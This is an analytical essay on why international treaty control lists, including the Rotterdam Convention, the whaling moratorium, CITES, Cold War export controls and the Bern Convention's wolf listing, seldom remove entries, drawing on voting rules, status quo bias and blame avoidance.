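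The parties had done something similar at their first conference in 2004. Rotterdam Convention (2015), an annotated text of the treaty, notes that they deleted the entries for certain formulations of two other insecticides, monocrotophos and parathion. They had listed both pesticides in full at the same meeting. The parties have therefore deleted three entries in total, although no chemical has left the list.

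This record cannot show that consensus stops removals, because no removal seems to have come far enough for anyone to block it. Governments may reasonably have decided not to try because they expected a veto. But supporters of listing chrysotile have brought it back to conference after conference, knowing that Russia and others would object. If anyone wanted a chemical off the list as much as these governments want chrysotile on it, there would probably be at least one failed attempt on record.

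### Who wants to change the consensus rule

At the Rotterdam Convention, the critics of consensus are the governments that want more listings. If consensus mostly kept chemicals from being removed from the list, its main critics should be the governments and industries that dislike controls.

In October 2016 twelve African states proposed to amend Article 22 of the Rotterdam Convention. According to the ITUC, the international trade union confederation, their text would have allowed a listing with 75 percent of the votes, and the International Chrysotile Association, an asbestos industry group, lobbied against it. The industry evidently thought that consensus protected its product. The conference discussed the proposal in 2017 without finishing, and its sponsors withdrew it in 2019, according to the convention's *Proposed amendments*.

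Switzerland, Australia and Mali then tried to get around the veto. In 2022 they proposed a new Annex VIII for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference could not agree to list. According to a brochure on the plan, Rotterdam Convention (2023), the parties could have added a chemical to this annex by a three-quarters vote. Only states that ratified the amendment would have taken part, so objectors could have stayed out. Mali later withdrew its sponsorship, but a dozen other governments joined.

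Nigeria called for a vote at the 2023 conference. Russia twice challenged the decision to hold one, and each challenge required a separate secret ballot, which took several hours. In the final ballot, 92 of the 132 parties voting supported the new annex, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023). That was 70 percent, seven votes short of the three quarters needed to amend the treaty. The amendment threshold therefore kept the consensus rule in place, even though a large majority wanted a way round it.

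The parties also disagree on a smaller question about voting, which is whether the conference may decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. The clause that would allow this remains in square brackets in the rules of procedure because the parties have not agreed on it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 3 May 2017* (2017) records that they left the brackets in place that year, and in 2025 they postponed the question again. Agreeing on the clause would not get the blocked chemicals listed, because the treaty itself requires consensus for Annex III.

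### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, the decision-making body of a 1946 treaty on whaling, sets catch limits in a schedule to the treaty. Changing them requires three quarters of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. In 1982 the commission set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. People often cite this moratorium as a temporary control that became permanent because a minority could block its removal.

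The table shows how many governments sided with the moratorium in four votes, including votes before and after 1982. It leaves out abstentions.

| Year | Question | For the moratorium | Against | Share for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Ten-year moratorium | 8 | 5 | 62% | Whaling stayed legal |
| 1982 | Zero catch limits | 25 | 7 | 78% | Moratorium adopted |
| 2006 | Declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary | 32 | 33 | 49% | Declaration adopted, moratorium unchanged |
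| 2018 | Japan's plan to resume commercial catches | 41 | 27 | 60% | Moratorium unchanged |

The moratorium on commercial whaling had about the same share of support in 1973 as in 2018, but whaling stayed legal after the first vote and banned after the second because changing the decision already in force required a three-quarters majority. This rule protected the whaling countries in the 1970s and has protected their opponents since the moratorium passed in 1982. The moratorium needed 24 of the 32 votes cast that year and got 25. If two of its supporters had voted against it, commercial whaling would have stayed legal for longer.

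The voters and the questions changed across these four votes, so the percentages do not track opinion within a fixed group. Fourteen commission members voted or abstained in 1973 and 70 did in 2018, and both sides had encouraged sympathetic governments to join. The 2006 declaration also had no legal effect.

### The review promised by 1990

The 1982 decision required the commission to carry out a comprehensive assessment of the moratorium's effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest, and to consider setting other catch limits. But the commission only had to consider a change, and the zero limits had no end date, so if the members failed to agree, the ban continued.

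The scientific work went ahead, although the commission had set no new commercial limits by the end of 1990. Its scientists developed a formula, the Revised Management Procedure, for calculating cautious catch limits from estimates of whale numbers. The commission accepted the formula in 1994 but would not use it until members also agreed on a system of inspection and observation, which they never did. Supporters of whaling saw this condition as a delaying tactic. Defenders of the condition could point to the Soviet Union, which had secretly caught large numbers of protected whales for decades, as evidence that limits meant little without inspection.

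In 2010 the commission's leadership proposed a compromise that would have given whaling countries limited quotas for ten years in return for catching fewer whales overall. The members could not agree, and the plan never came to a vote. Japan's 2018 proposal would have set catch limits for abundant stocks and allowed a simple majority to make some future changes. It won 27 votes, but a majority voted against it, so it would have failed even without the three-quarters rule.

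The rule mattered more in 2006, when a bare majority of governments declared the moratorium unnecessary. Under a simple majority rule, the same governments might have ended it, though some might have hesitated to vote for actual catches.

Japan had opted out of the moratorium by lodging a formal objection, but withdrew it because the United States threatened Japan's access to American fishing grounds. Japan stopped commercial whaling in 1988 but continued to catch whales under permits for scientific research. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993 while remaining a member. After the 2018 defeat, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and its ships began commercial whaling in Japanese waters the next day. It also ended its Antarctic hunts, so its departure did not fully undo the moratorium's effects.

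A high threshold without an opt-out can therefore lead a frustrated government to leave the treaty, which also frees it from the treaty's other controls. The Rotterdam Convention avoids this risk because a government that dislikes a listing can veto it.

### What happens when nobody can agree

The effect of a high threshold depends on what happens if a vote fails. For example, the whaling commission sets catch limits for indigenous communities for a fixed number of years at a time. In 2002, Japan and its allies blocked the three-quarters majority needed to renew the limit for bowhead whales. Without a new decision, Alaskan and Russian indigenous hunters would have lost their quota. The commission restored it at a special meeting later that year, and in 2018 it agreed that such limits could renew automatically under certain conditions.

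Here the three-quarters threshold let a minority threaten a permission, while in the case of the moratorium the same threshold let a minority preserve a ban. If the 1982 decision had made the zero limits lapse in 1990 unless the commission renewed them, supporters of the ban would have needed a three-quarters majority to keep it. Drafters can choose whether a measure lapses or continues by default separately from the voting rule. Some United Nations sanctions committees have switched the default to removal for certain names, which come off a list unless members agree to keep them.

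Even so, high thresholds explain only part of the record in other treaties. In 2025, most governments opposed loosening CITES controls on the peregrine falcon, so the proposal would have failed even under a simple majority. Removals are also rare under the 1961 drug convention, which requires only a simple majority of those voting. Lower thresholds could even make some lists grow faster. If the Rotterdam parties could decide by a three-quarters vote in 2027, they would probably list most of the eight waiting chemicals, and no removals are known to be waiting.

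## Why do governments and expert committees seldom propose removals?

Removals are rare partly because few are proposed. Whoever proposes one has to prepare the case and take responsibility for it, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Research on national regulation suggests two reasons why officials leave old controls in place. One is inertia, in which officials keep an entry because changing it takes effort or never occurs to them. The other is blame avoidance, which means choosing the option least likely to bring blame, even when another has better expected results. The treaty record has examples that fit each explanation, but it does not rule out the simpler one that most listed items are still dangerous.

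### Inertia

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the American federal organisations of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that 27 of the earlier group, about 15 percent, had disappeared. He concluded that such organisations were durable but not immortal, and admitted that his selection was biased. Fifteen percent would be a high rate for a treaty list. Over a similar period, governments have removed fewer than 2 percent of the species in the two main CITES appendices. The comparison is loose, because a species listing and a government bureau have little in common except that someone must decide to end each one.

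Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan wrote about a "regulatory ratchet" in *Going by the Book* (1982), their study of American rules that made little sense in particular cases. They proposed, among other remedies, giving officials more discretion. An inspector who can use judgement may overlook a pointless requirement without anyone repealing it. Such discretion also helps explain how an outdated rule can survive without much protest. For example, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention exempted castor oil mills from the reporting rules for ricin but kept ricin on the control list.

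Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) reported the best-known experiments on inertia in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave 486 unpaid students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. Some students saw a neutral version of a question, in which every option was new. Others saw the same options with one described as the existing arrangement. One question offered four ways for a highway safety commission to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. The share of students who gave 70 percent of the money to cars was 18 percent in the neutral version and 52 percent when that split was already the commission's policy.

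Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results of all such questions in two equations. If N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, then:

- 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo
- 0.83N choose it when a different option is the status quo

If half of a group would choose an option over one alternative in a neutral setting, about 59 percent would therefore choose it as the status quo. If the same equations held for a treaty conference, a removal would need about 60 percent support in a neutral setting to win half the votes. This figure is only an illustration, because students filling in a questionnaire are a poor model of diplomats with instructions from their governments.

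The equations apply equally to additions. When a government proposes to list a new chemical, the status quo is that the treaty does not control it, so the listing would also need about 60 percent support in a neutral setting. Status quo bias should therefore slow additions as much as removals, so although it can explain why old entries stay, it can't explain why governments keep adding new ones.

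People do move away from the status quo when they have reasons to. In another question, students acted as a water commissioner deciding how much water a town should get during a drought. They learned that the previous commissioner had allowed the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version, and their average answers were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. Raising the old figure by 200,000 thus raised the average answer by only about 47,000. Officials who reopen a treaty entry may similarly adjust it without removing it.

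*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the questions with 627 Americans recruited online. The original experiments were rather small and, by the replication's estimate, had on average a 57 percent chance of detecting effects of the size they reported. The replication found the bias in three of the four questions. It was strongest for the highway safety budget, the question closest to public policy, and weak or absent when people chose the colour of a car. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car question differed because changing a colour costs almost nothing and has a certain result. Neither condition holds when a delegate considers removing a pesticide from a treaty.

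Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected status quo bias to be stronger in real life, partly because their questionnaire always showed people an alternative. They wrote that in ordinary work a decision maker "may not even recognize the potential for a choice". This is probably the part of their argument most relevant to treaty lists. A proposal to list a chemical gives the conference a choice to make, but an existing entry can stay in the annex for decades without anyone having to decide whether to keep it.

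### How national policies accumulate

*The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, 2023) reviews attempts to measure whether governments add more policies than they remove. One method uses a grid in which each row is a problem a government might address, such as a particular air pollutant, and each column is an instrument it might use, such as a limit, tax or subsidy. Researchers count the filled cells. Italy's environmental policies filled 5 percent of the grid in 1976 and 37 percent in 2018. Across 21 wealthy countries, the average environmental portfolio grew fivefold between 1976 and 2020, while governments' capacity to carry out the policies stayed roughly constant.

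This is better than counting laws or pages, because a new law that only replaces an old one adds nothing. But net growth is weak evidence of a ratchet. Environmental policy was new in 1976, so almost any government would have added to it. Hinterleitner and colleagues also acknowledge that one cannot tell superfluous rules from useful ones by looking at totals. Social policy is a harder test, because governments have been under constant financial pressure to cut it. Adam, Hurka and colleagues report in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* that policies have accumulated there too.

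Hinterleitner and colleagues describe two causes that, unlike status quo bias, would favour additions over removals. First, policies create their own supporters by giving interest groups resources and a reason to organise. For example, companies that make a substitute for a banned chemical would lose sales if the ban ended. Second, the review cites experiments in which people asked to improve something looked for things to add and overlooked things to remove, even when removing something would have worked better. If delegates think this way, a committee that wants to reduce poisonings will look for another pesticide to list before it asks whether an old entry is wasting inspectors' time.

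Removal can also take a lot of work. In the United States, the first Trump administration made repealing regulations a priority, but courts blocked many of its attempts. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Embracing Ossification* attributes this largely to carelessness about the procedures agencies must follow. These officials wanted to remove rules, so unwillingness alone cannot explain why rules last.

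### Blame avoidance

Kent Weaver, another political scientist, argued in 1986 that voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains, and that politicians therefore try harder to avoid blame than to earn credit. He wrote that they can avoid blame by keeping a subject off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat, joining whichever side is winning, or even giving up their own power to decide.

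Each of these is easy to do with a treaty list. A government can keep a removal off the agenda by not proposing it, and can leave the matter to an expert committee that has no mandate to raise it. The expiry dates on Stockholm exemptions may appeal to governments for a similar reason, since a permission can end without any government voting against another's request.

Politicians can also claim credit for additions. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, which extends Weaver's theory and examines American asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s, treats the pursuit of credit and the fear of blame as parts of one calculation. A minister who helps to list a toxic chemical can announce it at home, but would be unlikely to boast of removing one.

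Critics of drug regulators make a similar argument. When a regulator approves a drug that injures people, the victims and their doctors know what happened, and a legislature may investigate. But when patients die because a useful drug was delayed, their families seldom know that it would have saved them. Officials are also honored for blocking a harmful drug, but not for approving a good one six months early. The American regulator Frances Kelsey deservedly received a presidential medal in 1962 for holding up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries.

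Drug regulators have also been blamed for being too cautious. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested against the slow approval of new treatments, and the US Food and Drug Administration made some drugs available sooner. These patients knew that the delay affected them and knew which drugs they were waiting for. Fear of blame therefore makes officials cautious only while the people harmed by caution are hard to identify or poorly organised.

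It is unclear how large the political risk is. *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) cites findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare benefits, which many scholars had thought especially dangerous politically. Politicians might still avoid cuts if they overestimate the risk. The electoral risk is probably even smaller for treaty lists, because hardly any voter knows how a delegate voted on a flame retardant. Delegates have more to fear from campaign groups, other delegations and a minister asking what went wrong.

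Blame would also fall unevenly on governments. If a delisted pesticide poisoned a village, journalists could quickly identify the government that proposed the change, because its name would be on the document. Governments that only joined the consensus would attract much less attention. Fear of blame should therefore discourage governments from sponsoring removals more than from accepting those sponsored by others.

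### When is a removal justified?

A simple rule shows how far fear of blame could distort decisions. Let p be the chance that a listed item is still dangerous, H the harm of wrongly removing it and C the cost of wrongly keeping it. If the parties remove the item, the expected harm is pH. If they keep it, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p)C, since keeping it is a mistake only if it is no longer dangerous. Removal is better when pH is less than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

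p < C / (C + H)

If wrongly removing an item is 20 times as bad as wrongly keeping it (C = 1 and H = 20), an item should be removed only when its chance of being dangerous is below the limit of 1/21, or 4.8 percent. An item with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous should stay on the list, even though it is probably harmless. A perfectly managed list could therefore contain many harmless items, and finding them later would not mean the treaty had failed.

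Suppose an official bears all of H, perhaps through a ruined career, but only a tenth of C, because importers and laboratories bear the rest. This official's limit is 0.1/20.1, or just under 0.5 percent. If an item has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, removing it has an expected harm of 0.40 and keeping it has an expected cost of 0.98, so it should be removed. But the official's share of that cost is only about 0.10, which is less than the 0.40 the official would bear by removing the item, so the official keeps it.

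The official also needs much stronger evidence. Suppose that experts start out thinking an item is as likely to be dangerous as not, and that each reassuring study is five times as likely if the item is harmless. Two such studies reduce the chance of danger to 3.8 percent, which is enough to justify removal. A third reduces it to 0.8 percent, but the official needs it below 0.5 percent, which takes a fourth. By then, opponents may have called the evidence insufficient at several conferences, and the official could have sincerely agreed each time.

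This distortion arises only if the official bears a larger share of the harm than of the cost. An official who bore a tenth of both would have the same 4.8 percent limit as everyone else. The two shares may be closer to equal for slow-acting pollutants. If a chemical takes fifteen years to build up in fish, the delegate who proposed delisting it will probably have moved to another job by the time anyone notices.

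Unlike the fear of blame, inertia in this model is a fixed amount of effort needed to act. Suppose that preparing a proposal takes effort equal to 0.2 on the same scale. The official can personally gain at most 0.1 from a removal, so they will not propose one even if the item is certainly harmless. Inertia therefore remains an obstacle even when evidence overcomes the fear of blame. Someone has to make the proposal easier to prepare or give the official a reason to make it.

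The numbers are invented, and H is especially hard to estimate. H depends partly on how quickly the parties could correct a mistake. If a fast relisting procedure reduced H from 20 to 5, the limit would rise from 4.8 to 16.7 percent, and the cautious official's limit would rise to about 2 percent. The trial period that CITES requires in Appendix II has a similar effect, because traders still need permits while governments watch what happens. A country that wants easier removals might therefore do better to ask for quick relisting than for a lower standard of proof.

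### Who puts items on the agenda

Additions also take effort, but an accident or attack can help them overcome the inertia that stops removals. It creates victims and press coverage, and governments want to be seen to act. The Salisbury poisoning helped get the novichoks listed in this way. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours less regulation, attributes much of the growth of American rules to such reactions. There is no comparable pressure to remove a listed item that turns out to be harmless, because the press rarely reports an absence of harm.

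The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* discusses the economist Robin Hanson's version of this argument. If governments tighten rules after every disaster but never loosen them after a long quiet period, the rules can only become stricter. Hanson adds that such a government might as well adopt the stricter rules at once, since it will end up with them anyway. According to the blog, the logic is sound but the premise is often false, because special interests weaken rules over time.

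That reply has some force for treaties, but only where an interested industry still exists. After a ban has been in force for years, the chemical's makers have often closed their plants or switched to selling the substitute. The people who would gain from a removal may be future users who don't yet know they would want it. In *Repealing Rules*, an article from the early 1980s, DeLong described American regulation as a one-way ratchet that had lasted almost fifty years, but thought the debate was beginning to change. Many of the industries under those rules were still operating and could argue for repeal, whereas a banned chemical may have no industry left to do so.

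Even when some people would benefit from a removal, they may be too scattered to act. Suppose that a removal would save 1,000 small importers $1,000 a year each, and that preparing the scientific case would cost $50,000. Together the importers would recover the money in under three weeks, but one paying alone would need 50 years, so each waits for someone else to pay.

A large user with an urgent problem can get a treaty changed quickly. The aviation industry's need for UV-328 led to a change in the Stockholm Convention within two years of the listing. But such a user usually wants permission only for its own purpose, and an exemption is easier to obtain than a removal because the control remains for everyone else. Once the exemption is in place, the best-organised potential sponsor of a removal has no reason to pursue one. This may be why treaties often loosen controls through exemptions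 but seldom through delistings.

Expert committees mostly work on the tasks in their mandates. The Stockholm committee has no mandate to reassess old entries, so it would be unfair to conclude that its members are unwilling to recommend removals. CITES does give its committees that task, and their reviews led to the three downgrades of 2022. The World Health Organization's drug committee recommended looser control of dronabinol, but the Commission on Narcotic Drugs did not follow its advice.

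These cases suggest that experts will propose looser controls when it is their job to consider them. But a mandate has limits, because a CITES review needs a government to volunteer for the study, and a political body still has to accept a committee's recommendation.

### What the treaty record can tell apart

The clearest case of inertia is probably the Caribbean monk seal. It was last reliably sighted in 1952, more than twenty years before CITES took effect, so its listing may never have protected a living animal. It stayed in Appendix I until the conference in late 2025. Species believed extinct occasionally reappear, which is a reason to wait for a while, but seventy years is a long time, and the risk of being blamed for removing the seal was tiny. When a government finally proposed the removal, the conference adopted it.

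Canada did the work and proposed downgrading the peregrine falcon more than once, so inertia cannot explain why the downgrade failed. Opponents said that the global data were insufficient. An official who feared blame would say that, but so would an impartial one who thought that a mistake would do great harm, so public statements and votes alone cannot show which kind of official opposed the downgrade.

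It is even harder to tell why the Rotterdam Convention's removal article remains unused. The listed chemicals may all still be hazardous, nobody may have checked, or governments may expect trouble if they propose a removal.

The small number of removals from the chemical lists is therefore weak evidence for any of the explanations. In the CITES reviews, 27 percent of species failed the criteria for their appendix. This is better evidence that some entries are in the wrong place, but the species reviewed were not a random sample.

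A random sample would be much more informative. If reviewers drew 300 CITES species at random and found that 27 percent failed the criteria, the true share would probably be within about five percentage points of that figure. The Stockholm Convention has only 37 listed chemicals, so its committee could review them all. Reviewers would need to do more than record a pass or a fail, because an item can fail a criterion and still be worth controlling. They should estimate the chance that it is still dangerous, as well as the costs of a mistake in either direction. With the invented costs used above, their estimates would sort the entries like this:

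| Chance that the item is still dangerous | Should it stay listed? | Likely reason if it is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.8% | Yes | The danger itself |
| Between 0.5% and 4.8% | No | Fear of blame, inertia or both |
| Below 0.5% | No | Inertia, since even the cautious official would gain from removing it if the work cost nothing |

If most entries fell in the top row, the shortage of removals would need no political explanation. If many fell in the bottom row, that would be a reason to give a committee the duty to propose removals. For entries in the middle row, it might help more to let a committee propose removals in its own name, so that no single government had to answer for them.

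Voting records could help distinguish fear of blame from inertia in the middle group. CITES allows secret ballots, which should make governments more willing to loosen controls if they mainly fear public criticism. If enough cases exist, it would be better to compare secret and open votes on the same item at different conferences than to compare all secret votes with all open ones, because governments tend to ask for secrecy on the most contested proposals.

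Experiments with officials could also help explain why they seldom propose removals. In *Addition Bias among Policymakers as Driver of Policy Accumulation*, Lenz, Knill and Steinebach designed an experiment that gave municipal and state officials policy problems to solve and prompted some of them to consider taking something away. It also varied the amount of conflict around the issue and the capacity to carry out a policy. Researchers could run the same experiment with treaty delegates. If a reminder that removal is possible led many more delegates to suggest it, they had probably been overlooking the option. If the reminder worked only on uncontroversial items, fear of blame would be the better explanation.

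## When have control lists been cut back?

Governments have mostly cut back control lists where a control hurt identifiable people who could keep asking for relief. Computer makers won repeated increases in the performance limit above which export controls applied. European governments lowered the wolf's protection status after refusing to do so several times. The United Nations has removed dozens of people and organisations from its sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State (ISIL). Of the three lists, only the sanctions list has had many entries removed entirely.

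### CoCom starts its list again

From 1950 the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. CoCom disbanded in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2019) explains that the lists of such regimes bind their members politically but not legally. Members agree on the lists by consensus and apply them through national law.

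The 1909 Declaration of London sorted wartime goods into two classes of contraband and a free list, but let each state move goods to a stricter list on its own (Evans 2014, *Revising export control lists*). Because other states did not have to agree to these changes, the contraband lists grew during the First World War until they covered almost all trade.

Outdated low-end items piled up on CoCom's list because removing an item required unanimity. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of American export controls, also blames the way the United States prepared its own position. Defence and intelligence agencies could propose as many items as they liked and never had to rank them, so they had an incentive to list anything that might conceivably help the Soviet Union. The study suggests giving them a fixed budget, for example 1,000 points, to divide among groups of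 items. An agency that wanted more control over one group would then have had to accept less over another.

In 1990, as the Cold War ended, CoCom's members decontrolled some items and began to build a new "core list" to replace the old one. Building a new list reverses the effect of a unanimity rule, because an item that governments disagree about stays on an old list but is left off a new one.

The method probably doesn't explain all of the cuts, because the Soviet threat was shrinking and governments had less reason to insist on old controls. The National Academies credited strong U.S. presidential leadership and called the construction of the core list "methodologically ad hoc".

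They also described a way to make removal automatic. On average, the West had stayed no more than eight years ahead of Soviet technology. Manufacturers would therefore report when they first shipped a product that set a performance record, and eight years later anything at that level would leave the list. Members could keep an exceptional item under control only by unanimously relisting it before the end of the seventh year. If computer performance doubled every 18 months, this rule would have freed machines about 40 times slower than the best new ones.

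### A limit that kept rising

Computers never left the list, but governments raised the performance limit above which a computer was controlled. Until the end of 2005, they measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the limit agreed among the Wassenaar members, as recorded in American regulations.

| Date | Limit | Compared with the previous limit |
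|---|---|---|
| Before the 2000 increase | 2,000 MTOPS | – |
| 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS | 3.3 times as high |
| By March 2002 | 28,000 MTOPS | 4.3 times as high |
| By December 2005 | 190,000 MTOPS | 6.8 times as high |
| 2006, under a new formula | 0.75 weighted teraflops | About the same |

The limit rose 95-fold in about six years. Some of this rise only kept pace with technology. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a limit of 2,000 would have had to reach 32,000 in six years to keep up with the fastest machines. The actual limit was about six times that, so either governments had loosened the control or the limit was already badly out of date in 2000.

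The Wassenaar members agreed on the new formula in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law. It counts trillions of floating-point calculations per second, weighted by the type of processor. The size of the increase depends heavily on which formula one uses. An American table of old and new limits pairs 2,000 MTOPS with 0.0004 weighted teraflops and 190,000 MTOPS with 0.75, so the same rise would be 95-fold under the old formula and almost 1,900-fold under the new one. These pairs were regulatory equivalents, not exact conversions.

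American rules still contained the 2,000 figure at that point because the United States kept stricter limits for North Korea and for countries it designated as supporters of terrorism. The increases therefore did not help every buyer.

The United States also let exporters ship many controlled computers without an individual licence, and it raised the limits for these shipments twice in 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration, then the agency in charge, cited continuing technological progress as the reason for the first increase. The second came that October, in the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

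| Destination and buyer | After the first 2000 rule | After the October 2000 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Middle tier of countries | 33,000 MTOPS | 45,000 MTOPS |
| Stricter tier, civilian buyers | 20,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |
| Stricter tier, military buyers | 6,500 MTOPS, then 12,500 from August | 28,000 MTOPS |

The limit for military buyers in the stricter tier more than quadrupled within a year. Congress had slowed this process a little. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping machines above a certain speed to countries in that tier, and a change to that threshold could take effect only 180 days after the president reported it to Congress.

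The multilateral limit later rose to the American level. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised the thresholds for other American controls from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS to match the level the members had agreed on. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* records another increase in the multilateral limit in December 2009.

### Why loosening became routine

A fixed limit on computer speed becomes stricter as computers get faster. Suppose an ordinary office computer runs at an eighth of the limit. If speeds double every 18 months, its successors will reach the limit in four and a half years, and exporters will then need licences for machines that any shop sells. Leaving the limit unchanged therefore burdened exporters more each year, whereas a pesticide's entry can stay unchanged for decades without covering any more pesticides.

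A numerical limit also lets governments loosen a control gradually. A delegate who supports raising the limit from 6,500 to 28,000 doesn't have to argue that computers are harmless, because the fastest machines stay under control. This should reduce the fear of blame. If a foreign army misuses a mid-range computer, critics will find it harder to trace the harm to one decision than if the army had used a delisted nerve agent.

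Another condition was foreign availability, meaning whether the target country could get the same item elsewhere. The National Academies argued that export controls are defensible in the long run only for items that governments can keep from their targets. Only a few firms may be able to build the fastest computer, but within several years many more can match it. A ban on exporting that machine then costs the exporter a sale without denying the buyer a computer. Foreign availability has no close equivalent for a toxic chemical, which does the same harm whoever makes it.

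The companies the control hurt were also easy to identify and well organised. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, American computer makers complained that the restrictions only hurt the country's commercial interests and that MTOPS no longer reflected innovation in the industry. The government consulted them before the October 2000 increase. Unlike the former makers of a long-banned chemical, they were losing sales and had new products to sell.

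The lists were probably easier to cut because a ministry with commercial interests ran much of the system. The National Academies recommended putting the Commerce Department in charge, although they acknowledged that its mission of promoting business could bias it towards relaxing controls. They worried that a new agency might have an interest in keeping controls that were no longer justified.

Some of the loosening may have been a mistake. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics argued that the government had not properly explained what the last several increases meant for national security. An industry strong enough to get an outdated limit raised may also be strong enough to weaken a useful one, and we can't tell from the number of increases which happened.

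### Deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The need for consensus did not stop the increases while members broadly agreed on what the controls were for. But Brockmann noted in 2019 that critics complained consensus was becoming harder to reach as the regimes admitted more members with more varied interests. Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, deadlock has held up changes to the lists.

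A single objection can block either a new entry or a higher limit. If a new entry is blocked, any member can still control the technology under national law. If a higher limit is blocked, the old one covers more ordinary products each year, and a member that stopped applying it would break a political commitment. Deadlock therefore leaves members freer to tighten controls than to loosen them. They can still reduce the burden by granting licences generously or, as the United States did in 2000, by waiving individual licences for many buyers.

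### The wolf in Europe

The Bern Convention is a wildlife treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a separate organisation from the European Union. Its 50 parties include the EU and four African countries. Two of the treaty's lists matter for the wolf. Governments must ban the deliberate killing, capture and disturbance of species in Appendix II, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing serious damage to livestock. They may allow hunting of species in Appendix III, but must regulate it to keep the populations out of danger (Council of Europe, 2024).

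Switzerland spent years trying to move the wolf from Appendix II to Appendix III. The Council of Europe's *The status of the wolf (Canis lupus) in Europe* (2006) was prepared for one such proposal. Swissinfo's *Wolf culling shot down by Strasbourg* reports that a Swiss request was rejected when the country had only about half a dozen wolves. In late 2018 the treaty's standing committee, on which all the parties sit, postponed its vote on another Swiss proposal while it waited for a study, according to the campaign site Wild beim Wild's *Europe* (2018). The committee rejected another attempt in 2022. Norway's 2019 proposal to downgrade the barnacle goose also failed.

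The EU opposed the Swiss proposal in 2022 and then changed its mind. Eunews' *The wolf will no longer be a strictly protected species* (2024) describes how this happened. The European Parliament had asked for a downgrade, and the European Commission invited local communities and scientists to send in data. The resulting survey found that Europe had more than 20,000 wolves, that their number had increased significantly over two decades, and that conflict with livestock farming was growing. The Commission proposed the downgrade in December 2023. The member states approved it in September 2024, and the EU sent it to the Bern Convention the next day.

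This change of position was decisive because of how the committee votes. Amending the appendices takes two thirds of all the parties, or 34 votes. The EU casts 27 votes, one for each of its member states. The remaining states have 22 votes, so no amendment can pass if the EU opposes it. If the EU proposes an amendment, it needs only seven more votes.

On 3 December 2024, eleven states outside the EU, including Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine, voted for the downgrade, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the 44th meeting of the Standing Committee* (2025). Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Monaco, Montenegro and the United Kingdom opposed it, while Tunisia and Turkey abstained. With the EU's 27 votes, the total in favour was 38, comfortably above the threshold, although only half of the non-EU states had supported the change. EU governments can adopt a common position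 by qualified majority, so some of the 27 votes may have come from countries that did not want the change.

Governments then had three months to object. Objections from 17 of them would have blocked the downgrade, while fewer would exempt only the objectors. The Czech Republic, Monaco and the United Kingdom objected, according to the Council of Europe's *Modification of wolf protection under the Bern Convention enters into force* (2025). The downgrade took effect for the other parties on 7 March 2025. The Czech objection is surprising, because the EU had cast the Czech vote in favour. The Czech Republic was also one of 12 countries that had declared when they ratified the treaty that they would not treat the wolf as strictly protected, so the downgrade changed little for them under the treaty.

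As with most CITES downgrades, some control remains. Governments must still keep wolf populations at a satisfactory level and report every two years on the exceptions they grant. The standing committee also asked its experts on large carnivores to monitor the wolf closely.

### Was the wolf's downgrade justified?

Critics say the EU's proposal had too little scientific support. Euronews (2024) quotes one who accused political leaders of using wildlife as a scapegoat for broader social problems. Five environmental and animal protection groups sued the EU in December 2024. According to the summary in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-634/24* (2025), they argue that the EU ignored scientific reports showing wolves still at significant risk, and that the decision was a political compromise with rural communities. They also argue that the EU relied on the same data in 2024 as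 in 2022, when it voted the other way.

If the data were the same, politics probably changed the EU's vote, though that would not show which vote was wrong. A growing population of more than 20,000 is good evidence that wolves in Europe are in less danger than they were, but it doesn't show that every regional population is secure.

The dispute is hard to settle because the treaty has no agreed test for a downgrade. Its only guidance on amending the appendices dates from 1997 and covers additions to Appendices I and II. Mackown, Scott and Brickett (2025) point out in *Proposals for improving the listing process* that nobody has to review a proposal independently before the vote, or track what happens to a species after its status changes. These gaps made the wolf easier to downgrade than a CITES species, but they also made the result easier to attack.

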